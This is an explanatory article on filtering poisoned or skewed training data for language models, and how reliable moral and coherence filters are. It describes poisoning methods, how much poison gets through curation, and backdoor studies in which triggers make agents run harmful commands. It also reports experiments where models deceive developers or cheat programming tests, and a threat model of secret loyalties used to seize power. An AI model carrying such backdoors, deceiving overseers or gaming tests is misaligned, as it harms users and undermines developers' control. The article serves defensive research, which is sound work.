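# Filtering poisoned or skewed training data by moral and coherence criteria, and how far such filters can be trusted

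## Training-data filters and what they are meant to catch

A training-data filter scores each document in a collection and removes those that score beyond a threshold. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use such filters because the models learn from more text than any staff could read, most of it written by strangers. In ordinary use, these filters mainly remove low-quality text. Researchers also study filters as a defence against people who write, alter or select documents to change how a model behaves.

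### Where the text comes from

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining. The developer trains it on a huge body of text, called a corpus, adjusting the model's internal numbers so that it predicts each word from the words before it. The developer then fine-tunes the model on a much smaller set of examples, often questions paired with good answers, to shape how it responds to users. Developers write or generate some of these examples and take others from public collections. Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data, hosts over 100,000 datasets, according to *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025).

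Pretraining text comes mostly from the open web, and much of it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3, an open pretraining corpus, while Wikipedia supplies 0.067%. A developer who vetted only the well-known sources would leave almost all of the documents unchecked.

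Developers run the archive through a curation pipeline before training a model on it. One program extracts the main text from each page. Simple rules then discard pages that are too short, too repetitive or too full of symbols. A language classifier discards pages that are not in the language the developer wants, and a quality classifier discards pages with a low score. Most pipelines also remove near-duplicates.

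Graf and colleagues estimated how much planted text would get through the pipeline. They worked on archived pages rather than the live web, replacing the public comments on the roughly 3.4% of sampled pages that had them with short passages. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the planted comments. Of the pages that remained, 28.8% passed the rules, 40.4% of those passed the English check, and 47.1% of those passed the quality classifier, for a combined pass rate of 5.5%. Multiplying all the stages gives an attempt on a random crawled page about a 0.13% chance of reaching the corpus. Pages with their original comments passed the three filters at a rate of 7.2%, which the researchers did not consider significantly different, so the pipeline removed most of the poison only because it removes most pages of any kind.

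### A score and a threshold

A filter gives each document *d* a score *s*(*d*) and compares it with a threshold *t*. If a high score means "suspicious", the filter removes *d* whenever *s*(*d*) > *t*. Quality filters usually give high scores to good text, so they remove documents that score below the threshold instead. The score may come from a fixed rule, a small classifier trained on examples, or an LLM judge, which is a language model prompted to rate or classify documents.

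Two numbers describe how well a filter works against poison. The detection rate is the share of poisoned documents that it removes. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean documents that it removes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a corpus of one million documents contains 1,000 poisoned ones:

| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Clean | 49,950 | 949,050 | 999,000 |

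The detection rate is 900/1,000, or 90%, and the false-alarm rate is 49,950/999,000, or 5%. Fewer than 2% of the removed documents were poisoned, because clean documents are so much more common, and 100 poisoned documents are still in the corpus. Whether those 100 are enough to matter depends on how many an attack needs. Lowering *t* removes more poisoned documents but also more clean ones. If the two rates are equal, the filter is no better against poison than deleting the same number of documents at random.

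### Junk, harm, poison and skew

What a filter can catch depends on what its score measures. A moral criterion is a learned standard for whether a document's content or values are acceptable for a model to learn from. A coherence criterion is a learned standard for whether a document is fluent, or consistent with itself, with other documents or with accepted knowledge. Coherence covers rather different properties, since a fluent document can be entirely false.

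Accidental junk is the easiest kind of bad data to filter. For example, a page's extracted text might consist of a cookie notice, a menu and the words "out of stock" forty times. A coherence criterion that measures fluency should catch this page, but a moral criterion won't, because the text contains nothing immoral.

Moral criteria are meant to catch openly harmful text, which filtering by fluency score can miss. A recruiting pamphlet for a violent racist group, for example, may be well written and consistent throughout, so it would pass.

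Poisoned data are training documents that someone has written or altered to change the trained model's behaviour. One example that Graf and colleagues wrote for their experiments is a short exchange asserting that Citroën is a better choice than Renault for electric vehicles. It is polite, grammatical and similar to ordinary posts on motoring forums. It contains nothing that a moral criterion would exclude, and a coherence criterion could catch it only by comparing it with other evidence about the two makes. False medical advice is easier to catch in principle, because it can be checked against an accepted body of knowledge, but it is also more dangerous. AIhub's *What is AI poisoning* (2025) describes an experiment in which a small amount of medical misinformation made models more likely to spread harmful errors, although they scored as well as clean models on standard medical tests.

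Skewed data are even harder to catch. A training set is skewed when someone has deliberately tilted its selection or proportions, even if no single document is false or harmful. For example, someone might compile news articles about a drug company and leave out half of the critical ones. Every remaining article could be true, decent and well written. A document-level filter, which checks each document separately, cannot find the fault under either criterion because the fault lies in the missing articles. Only a corpus-level test, which checks the proportions or patterns of the whole set, might find it. Fendley and colleagues found that almost all research on poisoning concerns text that attackers insert or substitute, and they call poisoning by deletion understudied.

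### Who would do it, and what for

The attacker with the least power is an outsider who can only publish on the web. Graf and colleagues assume that this attacker does not know which pages a crawler will fetch and has no access to the developer's code, data or model. The attacker can, however, post comments and test publicly released filters at home. The researchers also found that automated web advertisements fail as a route, because Common Crawl stores a page before the scripts that load the advertisements have run.

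A contributor to a dataset has more direct access to training data than an outsider. Contributors can upload a collection that developers may adopt, or add examples to an existing one, so they can supply text already formatted for fine-tuning. An outsider can sometimes become a contributor by buying expired web addresses, because some datasets are only lists of addresses, and whoever buys an expired one controls what later users download from it. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about $60 would have been enough to poison 0.01% of either of two large collections of captioned images in this way.

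An insider at the developer, or an intruder with an insider's access, may be able to change the filter or add documents after it has run. The developer itself can also reshape the corpus to suit its views. Filters protect against these people to very different degrees, and they do nothing about what Fendley and colleagues call model poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the training procedure and hands over a finished model.

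Attackers differ in their aims as well as their access. Some want to sabotage the model by making it less accurate or prone to nonsense on certain topics. Others want to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Researchers measure backdoors by the attack success rate, which is how often the trained model shows the behaviour the attacker wanted. Early experiments often used a meaningless string such as "cf" as the trigger to make a text classifier give the wrong answer. Later ones used subtler triggers, such as a particular sentence structure. Ordinary testing can miss a backdoor because the model works normally when the trigger is absent. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note, describes the most serious version in the literature, in which an attacker uses poisoned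 data to give advanced AI systems secret loyalties and then seizes power with their help.

The third common aim, making a model favour an opinion, needs no trigger and overlaps with ordinary marketing. Koebler (2026), in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, reported that peptide sellers were spamming a forum for "biohackers" to influence the answers people get from ChatGPT and Google. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, said in AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) that whether such a thing counts as poisoning or as a brand campaign depends on one's perspective. This is difficult for filters because the definition of poisoned data depends on the writer's purpose. An enthusiast and a paid agent can publish the same paragraph about a car, and a filter that has only the text must treat them alike.

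### Poison Fountain

The best-documented attempt at sabotage by outsiders is Poison Fountain, a web service that came to public notice in January 2026. *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) draws on an earlier report in *The Register* and on the project's website. On the website, the organisers cite the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's view that machine intelligence threatens the human species, and say they want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". An anonymous member told *The Register* that regulation cannot stop a technology that has already spread around the world, and called the project a weapon. The same person said the members work for major US AI companies, a claim that rests on that person's word. If it is true, the members are industry insiders, though they are using an outsider's method.

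Participating website owners forward requests from AI companies' crawlers to the service, which generates new text or code for each request. Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses in August 2026 and had three people check a sample of 322. The checkers found fabricated facts, misuse of programming tools or broken logic in 68% of the sample. One document was a fluent sports report about the Fort Worth Astros, a baseball team that does not exist. The three checkers agreed almost perfectly about which documents were defective. Six language models given the same instructions agreed with the human labels much less, scoring between 0.16 and 0.57 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

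The same team ran the output through public curation pipelines. A pipeline for source code removed 6.4% of Poison Fountain's code and 5.0% of ordinary code from GitHub, so its detection rate was barely above its false-alarm rate. Three pipelines for prose removed 49.2%, 87.0% and 99.9% of Poison Fountain's prose, most of which resembles technical documentation. But the pipeline that removed 99.9% of the poison also removed 99.8% of genuine technical documentation, and the one that removed 87.0% of the poison removed 99.7% of the genuine documentation. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the pipelines were reacting to the format, and that none of them removed the text for its errors.

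It is unclear how much of this reaches a model. According to a blog entry on bubbles.town, the organisers' target is one terabyte of poison a day by the end of 2026. From January through June, Common Crawl captured 14 documents from the Poison Fountain feed. The comparison is a little unfair, since AI companies also run their own crawlers and do not publish what these collect. Still, the project looks more like the work of one determined person than a mass movement. It has had its own Reddit forum since February 2026, and the developer wrote 53.6% of the posts there whose author is known. The project's effect on any AI model remains unknown. Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on the output, and they tested only public pipelines, which may differ from companies' private ones.

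Other communities are larger. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* described a growing movement that hopes to make future models less useful, and Stuff's *In the face of rampant AI* (2026) compared data poisoning to the sabotage workers have long used in labour disputes. AdNews reported that one Reddit group had 46,000 followers in August 2026, though the article calls it r/poison in one place and r/poisonai in another. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against r/poisonai because the content is clearly satire.

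The movement's most famous success probably has nothing to do with training. In June 2026, members of r/poisonai spread a false story that Donald Trump had died of rabies after his vice president bit him, and the AI summaries on the search engine DuckDuckGo repeated it as news. The posts gave 7 June as the date of death, and Dellinger (2026) reported the error on 25 June in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*. Eighteen days is very little time to collect text, train a model and release it. It is far more likely that the search tool fetched the posts when a user asked and summarised them. The same probably applies to a case quoted in Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data*, in which a writer invented a hot-dog-eating championship on a personal website and leading chatbots were repeating the result within 24 hours. A filter on training data cannot prevent such errors, because the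 false text never passes through it.

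## How much poisoned text is enough to matter

Recent experiments have found that an attacker doesn't need to control a certain percentage of the pretraining data to plant a backdoor. The evidence for other kinds of poison is mixed. Until 2025, researchers who studied poisoned pretraining usually assumed that the attacker did need a certain percentage. That would make large models fairly safe, because even 0.1% of a huge corpus is more text than most attackers could plant.

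### The 250-document result

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They gave larger models proportionally more text, about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data and trained three models for each combination, 72 in all.

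The planted backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a text, and counted the attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's, so the attack did about the same damage to the largest model with a share more than twenty times smaller.

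Two further experiments had similar results. In one, a partly trained model learned to switch from English to German when it saw a trigger, and its success rate depended on the number of poisoned examples it had seen, whether these made up 0.1% or 5% of the data. In the other, the team fine-tuned a chat model to obey harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

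Anthropic, whose researchers worked on the study, calls the planted behaviours "low-stakes" and says it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Earlier work had found gibberish easier to plant than behaviours such as writing insecure code. Souly and colleagues did not give their poisoned pretrained models the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

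The main caveat for judging filters is that the 250 documents went straight into the training data. Most of them contained long runs of random words, which a fluency filter might well have caught. An attacker on the open web would also have to publish far more than 250 documents to get that many into a corpus. Graf and colleagues put the number at between 100,000 and one million pages, based on their estimate of how rarely a planted comment survives curation.

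### A more dangerous behaviour

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant a lasting backdoor that would do more harm than making a model produce gibberish. It was meant to make an agent, a model that carries out tasks by issuing commands on a user's computer, run a harmful command whenever a trigger appeared. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, then turned each into an agent using only clean data. In the main experiments, poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining tokens, or roughly 500,000 documents, based on the paper's figure of 50,000 documents at 0.01%.

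They used two kinds of trigger: ordinary text that could occur in a user's own request, and a rare string that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The results for the 4-billion-parameter model, after all its training, were:

| Poisoned documents | Share of tokens | Trigger | Success in at least one of 32 tries | Success per try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 500,000 | 0.1% | ordinary text | 92.7% | 50.9% |
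| about 500,000 | 0.1% | rare string | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| 50,000 | 0.01% | rare string | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 2,500 | 0.0005% | rare string | 1.4% | 0.07% |
| 250 | 0.00005% | ordinary text | 0% | 0% |

The first two rows are averages over three training runs, and the others are single runs.

The headline figure of 92.7% depends on a generous counting rule. The researchers gave the agent each test request 32 times and counted the request as a success if the agent produced the harmful command at least once. They reason that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The rule is sensible for judging whether anyone will eventually come to harm, but it is much less informative about how often the backdoor fires, and it can make a weak backdoor look strong. If each try had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 32 tries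 would be 1 − 0.98³², or about 48%. Counted per try, the strongest attack worked about half the time, which is still alarming.

The rule matters most at the bottom of the range. The test had 1,000 requests, so 1.4% means that 14 of them produced the harmful command at least once, and 0.07% per try means about 22 commands in 32,000 attempts. The model never produced the command on the same tasks without the trigger, so the effect is probably real. But it comes from one run, which used the weaker trigger, and a run with twenty times as many poisoned documents scored lower, which the researchers attribute to noise. The paper's abstract gives the 92% and the 0.0005% in the same sentence, so a reader could easily miss that they come from different triggers.

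With 250 documents, the attack failed in all five runs, across three model sizes and both triggers. The 250-document figure from Souly and colleagues therefore does not carry over to this behaviour, at least in models this small. That may change with size. At 0.1% poison with the ordinary trigger, the rate of success in at least one of 32 tries rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. The researchers expect production models, which are far larger, to be at least as vulnerable, but they lacked the resources to test this.

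Hu and colleagues added poisoned documents to FineWeb, a public corpus of cleaned web text, and trained models on the result without testing any data filter. They argue that a filter would have to catch nearly every poisoned document, because an attack needs few of them and theirs read like ordinary technical prose. The second reason is plausible, but the first fits their own figures less well. Removing a random 90% of the 500,000 poisoned documents would leave 50,000, and with that number the attack on the 4-billion-parameter model succeeded on 0.8% of requests, against 20.0% in the matching run with all 500,000. But the attack reached 20.8% on a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with 50,000 poisoned documents in a smaller corpus, so single runs are a poor guide here.

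### Count or share

Collecting more clean text protects a model only if the effect of poisoning depends on the poisoned share of the training data, rather than on the number of poisoned documents. If the share matters, a filter that removes only part of the poison also helps.

For backdoors, most of the evidence suggests that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an agent 161 times to take a hidden harmful action in response to a trigger, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. They counted the backdoor as installed if it fired on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met this threshold, even when poison was close to half the data, but success became common from about 1,000. Their clean data varied only fourfold, from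 795 to 3,181 examples, so this is a weaker test of dilution than Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, which covered a hundredfold range.

The share of poisoned examples still mattered in one respect, because when they outnumbered clean ones, the agent often took the harmful action even without the trigger, which makes a backdoor easy to notice. Of the 36 installed backdoors where poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 caused the harmful action on at most 2% of ordinary requests, compared with only 7 of the 27 where poisoned examples were the majority.

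By contrast, *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of poisoned examples, rather than their number, determined how well fine-tuning made a model favour a chosen person or institution. 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000.

The pretraining experiments by Graf and colleagues don't fit a simple rule in which backdoors depend on the amount of poison and opinions depend on its share of the data. They planted praise for one company over its rival, with no trigger, in models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and measured how often each model preferred the favoured company. Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so a 65-million-parameter model with 0.01% poison and a 709-million-parameter model with 0.001% both saw somewhat under 300,000 poisoned tokens. Their preferences shifted by similar amounts, 9.5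 and 11.1 percentage points, despite the tenfold difference in share. Clean fine-tuning then removed most of the effect in the larger models. At 1.3 billion parameters, shifts of 11 to 19 points shrank to about 3 or less.

Clean text may dilute poison only when it bears on the same behaviour. Ordinary documents almost never contain a backdoor's trigger, so even a billion more of them would teach the model almost nothing about how to respond to it. Similarly, few web pages compare Citroën with Renault, so little clean text would dilute poison about that comparison. But in a small fine-tuning set where every example shapes how the model answers in general, each clean example may counteract the poison. This conjecture would account for most of the disagreement.

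In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) exactly solved a model of a single artificial neuron that sorts points into two classes. They derived how strong a trigger, α, an attacker needs when a share π of one class is poisoned. If the neuron can only weigh its existing inputs, α must grow in proportion to π^(−1/2) as π shrinks. If it can learn a new feature, it develops a detector for the trigger itself, and α need only grow as π^(−1/4). A share 100 times smaller then requires a trigger about 3 times stronger, instead of 10 times. This helps explain why adding clean data protects so little, but it doesn't imply that a fixed number of poisoned examples is enough at any corpus size, since the trigger must still get somewhat stronger as the corpus grows. The supporting experiments used synthetic data and small image collections, so applying the result to language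 models is a large extrapolation.

Sabotage of a model's general quality is a different matter, and there the share is the natural measure. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared models trained with and without random corruption and measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, Δ. It roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C ε^a

Here ε is the poisoned share of the tokens, and C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. The experiments used larger poisoned shares than backdoor studies do. Under this law, a filter that cuts the poisoned share by a factor of ten divides the damage by 10^a, so even an imperfect filter always reduces the damage. But if a backdoor takes hold above some threshold amount of poison, a filter that removes most of the poison and still leaves enough to reach the threshold achieves almost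 nothing.

Adding clean data can even strengthen the effect of poisoned data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating at programming tests, each with an instruction to care only about passing. Under that instruction, the model then gave misaligned answers (ones its developers would not want) about 7% of the time, much like a model that had not been fine-tuned. When the researchers mixed in clean examples with an ordinary instruction, so that only 20% of the data was poisoned, the rate rose to 16%. They attribute the rise to the contrast that the clean examples provide, without which training does not push the model to connect the bad behaviour with the special instruction.

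The same poisoned documents can be nearly harmless in one training set and create a backdoor in another, though this has been shown only in small models on datasets built for the purpose. A filter that judges the poisoned documents alone cannot tell which will happen.

### What a filter would have to achieve

Suppose a corpus has *N* documents, of which *M* are poisoned, and a filter has detection rate *r* and false-alarm rate *f*. The filter leaves *M*(1 − *r*) poisoned documents in the corpus and removes *f*(*N* − *M*) clean ones. The share of removed documents that are poisoned is

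*rM* / (*rM* + *f*(*N* − *M*))

Take a billion documents with 2,500 poisoned, the smallest number that had any effect on Hu and colleagues' finished 4-billion-parameter agent. A filter with 90% detection and 1% false alarms removes 2,250 poisoned documents and about 10 million clean ones. About 0.02% of what it removes is poison, and 250 poisoned documents stay in. That is the number that sufficed for Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor. Changing one rate at a time gives:

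| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Poisoned documents left | Clean documents removed | Poison among removed documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 1,250 | 10 million | 0.012% |
| 90% | 1% | 250 | 10 million | 0.022% |
| 99% | 1% | 25 | 10 million | 0.025% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 250 | 1 million | 0.22% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 250 | 100,000 | 2.2% |

How much poison gets through depends only on the detection rate. But because clean documents outnumber poisoned ones by 400,000 to one, a better detection rate hardly changes the share of removed documents that are poisoned, and only fewer false alarms can raise it much. For half of the removed documents to be poisoned at 90% detection, the filter could wrongly remove at most about one clean document in 440,000.

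Losing 1% of the clean text matters little for a pretraining corpus, because curation already discards most pages. The false alarms are a bigger problem when someone wants to know whether an attack took place. Reading the 10 million removed documents at one minute each would take one person more than 80 working years.

The detection rate a defender needs also depends on how much the attacker can plant. If an attack needs *k* documents to work and *M* of them reach the filter, the filter must remove more than a fraction 1 − *k*/*M*. With *k* = 250, it must remove more than 50% of 500 documents, 90% of 2,500 or 99% of 25,000. A filter that detects 90% of poisoned documents therefore makes the attacker plant ten times as many, and one that detects 99% makes the attacker plant a hundred times as many. The extra volume could defeat someone posting comments by hand, but it is less of an obstacle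 to someone who can generate documents automatically and upload a whole dataset.

The arithmetic also applies the same detection rate to every attack. Documents from one attacker tend to resemble each other, so a filter may catch most of them or miss nearly all of them. An average detection rate of 90% over many test attacks could therefore mean that the filter catches every document from nine attacks in ten and none from the tenth.

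## Filters that judge documents by moral standards

A moral filter starts from a written description of what a model should not learn from. *Building Safer AI from the Ground Up* (Clarke, 2024) proposed an early version. A developer would describe an unwanted behaviour, such as deception, and a language model would rate every training document from 0 to 100 for how likely it was to display that behaviour. The developer would delete the documents with the highest ratings and have the language model rewrite those in the middle. Clarke did not train a model on the result. The teams that later trained models on filtered text used much cheaper programs to scan the corpus, because running a capable language model on all of it costs too much.

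### From written principles to removed text

In the usual design, people write principles, sometimes called a constitution, that describe unacceptable content. An LLM judge applies them to a sample of documents and labels each one acceptable or unacceptable. The developer trains a small classifier to reproduce the labels, runs it over the whole corpus and removes the documents or single tokens that score above a threshold.

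Every step can introduce errors. The principles cover only what their writers thought of, and some poison is hard to exclude without excluding much else. A rule broad enough to exclude Graf and colleagues' planted praise of Citroën would also exclude honest car reviews.

Rare attacks may never appear in the labelled sample. If 2,500 documents in a billion are poisoned, a random sample of 100,000 contains 0.25 poisoned documents on average, so the classifier will probably be trained without a single example. The judge can also mislabel documents that are in the sample. Developers who take their labels from another source, such as agreement with other texts, inherit that source's errors, and an attacker may have poisoned the text used to train the classifier.

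The classifier makes further mistakes because it learns which words and phrases tend to accompany the judge's labels, rather than applying the principles itself. It may therefore remove a history of chemical warfare but keep a courteous essay in favour of it, or remove too much text by or about particular groups of people. These mistakes add to the judge's, so if the judge recognises 90% of the documents that the principles forbid, and the classifier recognises 90% of those, the filter catches only about 81%.

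Removal is also a compromise. Deleting a whole document loses whatever was good in it, but if a filter deletes only the offending tokens, a model may still learn something from the words around them.

### Removing a dangerous topic

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, built a filter of this kind at Anthropic to keep information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data. They had no labelled documents to test it on, so they generated some. The harmless ones were answers by the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to ordinary science questions. The harmful ones were answers to weapons-related questions by a version of the same model trained only to be helpful. The researchers compared classifiers by their F1 score, which combines precision *P*, the share of flagged documents that are harmful, with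 recall *R*, which is another name for the detection rate:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with the constitution, scored 0.96. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, scored 0.94, and the team used it to scan the corpus because Claude was too expensive.

A high F1 score on a test set can mislead, because F1 depends on how common harmful documents are. A filter that catches 94% of harmful documents and wrongly flags 6% of harmless ones has an F1 of 0.94 if half the documents are harmful, but only 0.03 if one in a thousand is.

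The prompted Claude came first in the comparison on generated documents. But when Chen and colleagues added it as a second stage after the small classifier, the filtering slightly raised the trained model's score on weapons questions instead of lowering it. They suggest that real web pages differ too much from the generated ones, and that it is hard to convey in a prompt what "harmful" means.

Filtering with the small classifier alone lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing, the 33% reduction the researchers report. They found no significant loss in other abilities. They also read some flagged documents and found the kind of information they had meant to remove. This is reassuring about false alarms, but it doesn't measure how much harmful text the classifier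 missed.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, got a larger effect with a cruder filter. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and tried to keep out biology that could help someone make a weapon. A language model compiled a list of terms that suggest such content from 24,453 scientific papers. Documents with at least two of these terms could go to a small classifier for a final decision. But for the first 500 billion tokens, the two main filtered models relied on the keyword list alone, which removed 8.42% of the documents. The classifier affected only the last 50 billion tokens of one of them.

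The filtered models scored close to chance on the questions about biological threats that were hardest to game, with no apparent loss of unrelated knowledge. They still did worse than the unfiltered model after the researchers fine-tuned them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant papers. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. But when the prompt for each question included a summary of a paper that contained the answer, the filtered models did nearly as well as the unfiltered one.

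EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account from one of the research groups involved, reports that removing so much text did so little harm that the team came to see filtering too little as a more common concern than filtering too much. A defender who can lose 8% of a corpus without much harm can set a strict threshold, but strictness helps against poison only if poisoned documents tend to score higher than clean ones.

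O'Brien and colleagues also tried something close to poisoning their own model. They had a language model rewrite the biology papers with false information, hoping that a model trained on the rewritten papers would learn wrong facts about biological threats. This did not work, and training on the false papers often raised scores on the threat questions. The researchers suspect that the falsehoods did not form a coherent false belief because they were written separately. If so, Poison Fountain may have the same weakness, since it generates new text for every request.

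Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed single tokens as well as whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to remove medical ability while keeping knowledge of biology. To label tokens, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable subject. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, or if it was next to a medical token and activated any medical feature, even weakly. A 224-million-parameter classifier trained on these labels reached an F1 of 0.894 on web text.

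Removing tokens did far more damage to medical ability than removing documents. With token filtering, the largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 when the researchers removed whole documents. Token filtering could also help against a short passage planted on a respectable page, such as the comments in Graf and colleagues' experiments. A document-level filter must either keep the passage or discard the whole page, while a token-level filter can remove just the passage if the classifier recognises it.

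Rathi and Radford then measured the effect of bad labels by flipping some of the classifier's decisions at random. Even a small increase in errors made the filter much weaker. A stricter threshold could make up for a poor classifier, given a large enough model, but the model also lost some of the abilities they wanted to keep. Random errors are a milder test than a deliberate attack, because text that an attacker has written to look harmless would produce errors that all favour the attacker.

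Chen and colleagues, O'Brien and colleagues, and Rathi and Radford all filtered by topic. A keyword list removes warnings about biological weapons along with instructions for making them. None of these experiments included planted documents designed to get past the filter. O'Brien and colleagues tested an adversary who tries to restore missing knowledge after training, whereas a poisoner acts before training and needs a document to stay in the corpus.

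Poisoned text often has no distinctive vocabulary, so it is harder to filter than virology. EleutherAI notes that filtering seems to work for biological risks but not for toxicity. Rathi and Radford point out that a model will also have met the words of toxic text in harmless contexts. The same is true of the words in a planted opinion about cars. A moral filter should work best when the planted behaviour is visible in the text. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, the poison taught a model to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. An LLM judge might well have objected to the obedient answers without knowing about the trigger, but the researchers did not test this.

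### Removing bad examples or adding good ones

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, filtered for something closer to values. They wanted to know whether models behave badly partly because they are trained on so much text about AI behaving badly. Their filter, again a list of terms, flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data. It removed general discussion of AI and text that portrays non-human intelligences negatively, such as stories about the murderous computer HAL 9000. They trained other models on the full corpus plus generated documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved either well or badly.

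The researchers tested the models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 4,174 scenarios. Each scenario offered an AI assistant two actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers. The generated documents covered the situations in one set of questions but not in the other:

| Training data | Misaligned choices, covered situations | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
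| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Examples of good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |
| Examples of bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |

Adding 1% of good examples worked much better than removing 9% of the corpus, and doing both worked about as well as adding alone. The researchers point out that the filtered model's training data contained almost nothing about AI in high-stakes situations. The good examples often described an AI that considered the misaligned action and decided against it. The advantage lasted through the later training that turns a model into an assistant. When the researchers prompted the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the unfiltered model. Adding the examples lowered average scores on seven ability tests by two to four percentage points.

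These are simple two-way choices by fairly weak models, and the team had the resources for only one training run per dataset. Still, the result gives defenders another option, since good examples can offset bad text that a filter misses. Defenders need to know which behaviour to write examples about, however, and they do not know this when a backdoor is hidden. The experiment also shows that a small amount of unobjectionable text can strongly influence a model's choices. The added examples of bad behaviour had a much weaker effect, which did not extend to situations the examples did not cover.

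### Filtering until the model accepts its own corpus

All of these teams filtered their data once. Young (2026), in *If It's Nice, Do It Twice*, proposed filtering repeatedly, with each newly trained model as the next judge. Given a corpus *D*, written principles φ and a threshold τ, the algorithm is:

1. Start with *C*₀ = *D*.
2. Train a model *M*ₙ on the current corpus *C*ₙ.
3. Have *M*ₙ score every document *d* in *C*ₙ against the principles, and keep only those with Score(*M*ₙ, *d*, φ) < τ. These form *C*ₙ₊₁.
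4. Go back to step 2, for a chosen number of rounds.

If the process runs long enough, it should produce what Young calls a self-consistent corpus, in which every document is scored as acceptable by the model trained on that corpus. Young expects the first model to catch crude material such as slurs, and hopes that later models, trained on cleaner text, will detect subtler harm. The paper contains no experiments. Each round needs a newly trained model, and Tice and colleagues needed roughly 20,000 hours of computing on one high-end chip for each of theirs. At that rate, ten rounds would take about 200,000 hours, though Young calls the experiment cheap.

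The process must eventually settle, because each round can only remove documents and the corpus is finite. (Young's limit on the number of rounds also assumes that training twice on the same corpus gives the same model.) But this proof holds for any filter, including a bad one. A filter that removes everything ends with a self-consistent corpus, because an empty corpus contains nothing to reject. A model that has learned from propaganda to rate propaganda as acceptable also ends with a self-consistent corpus. A model's approval of its own training corpus is therefore no evidence that the corpus is good, and Young accepts that the method guarantees self-consistency but not agreement with human values.

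Young also argues that repeated filtering works even if the filter never improves. If each round removes a share *p* of the remaining harmful documents, the share left after *n* rounds is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. But *p* can stay constant only if the filter makes different errors each round. An unchanged filter would remove nothing in the second round, because every remaining document has already scored below the threshold. Successive models differ, but they learn from much the same text and apply the same principles, so many errors should recur.

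Suppose that every round misses the same share *b* of the original harmful documents and removes a share *q* of the other remaining ones. The share left after *n* rounds is then

*b* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ

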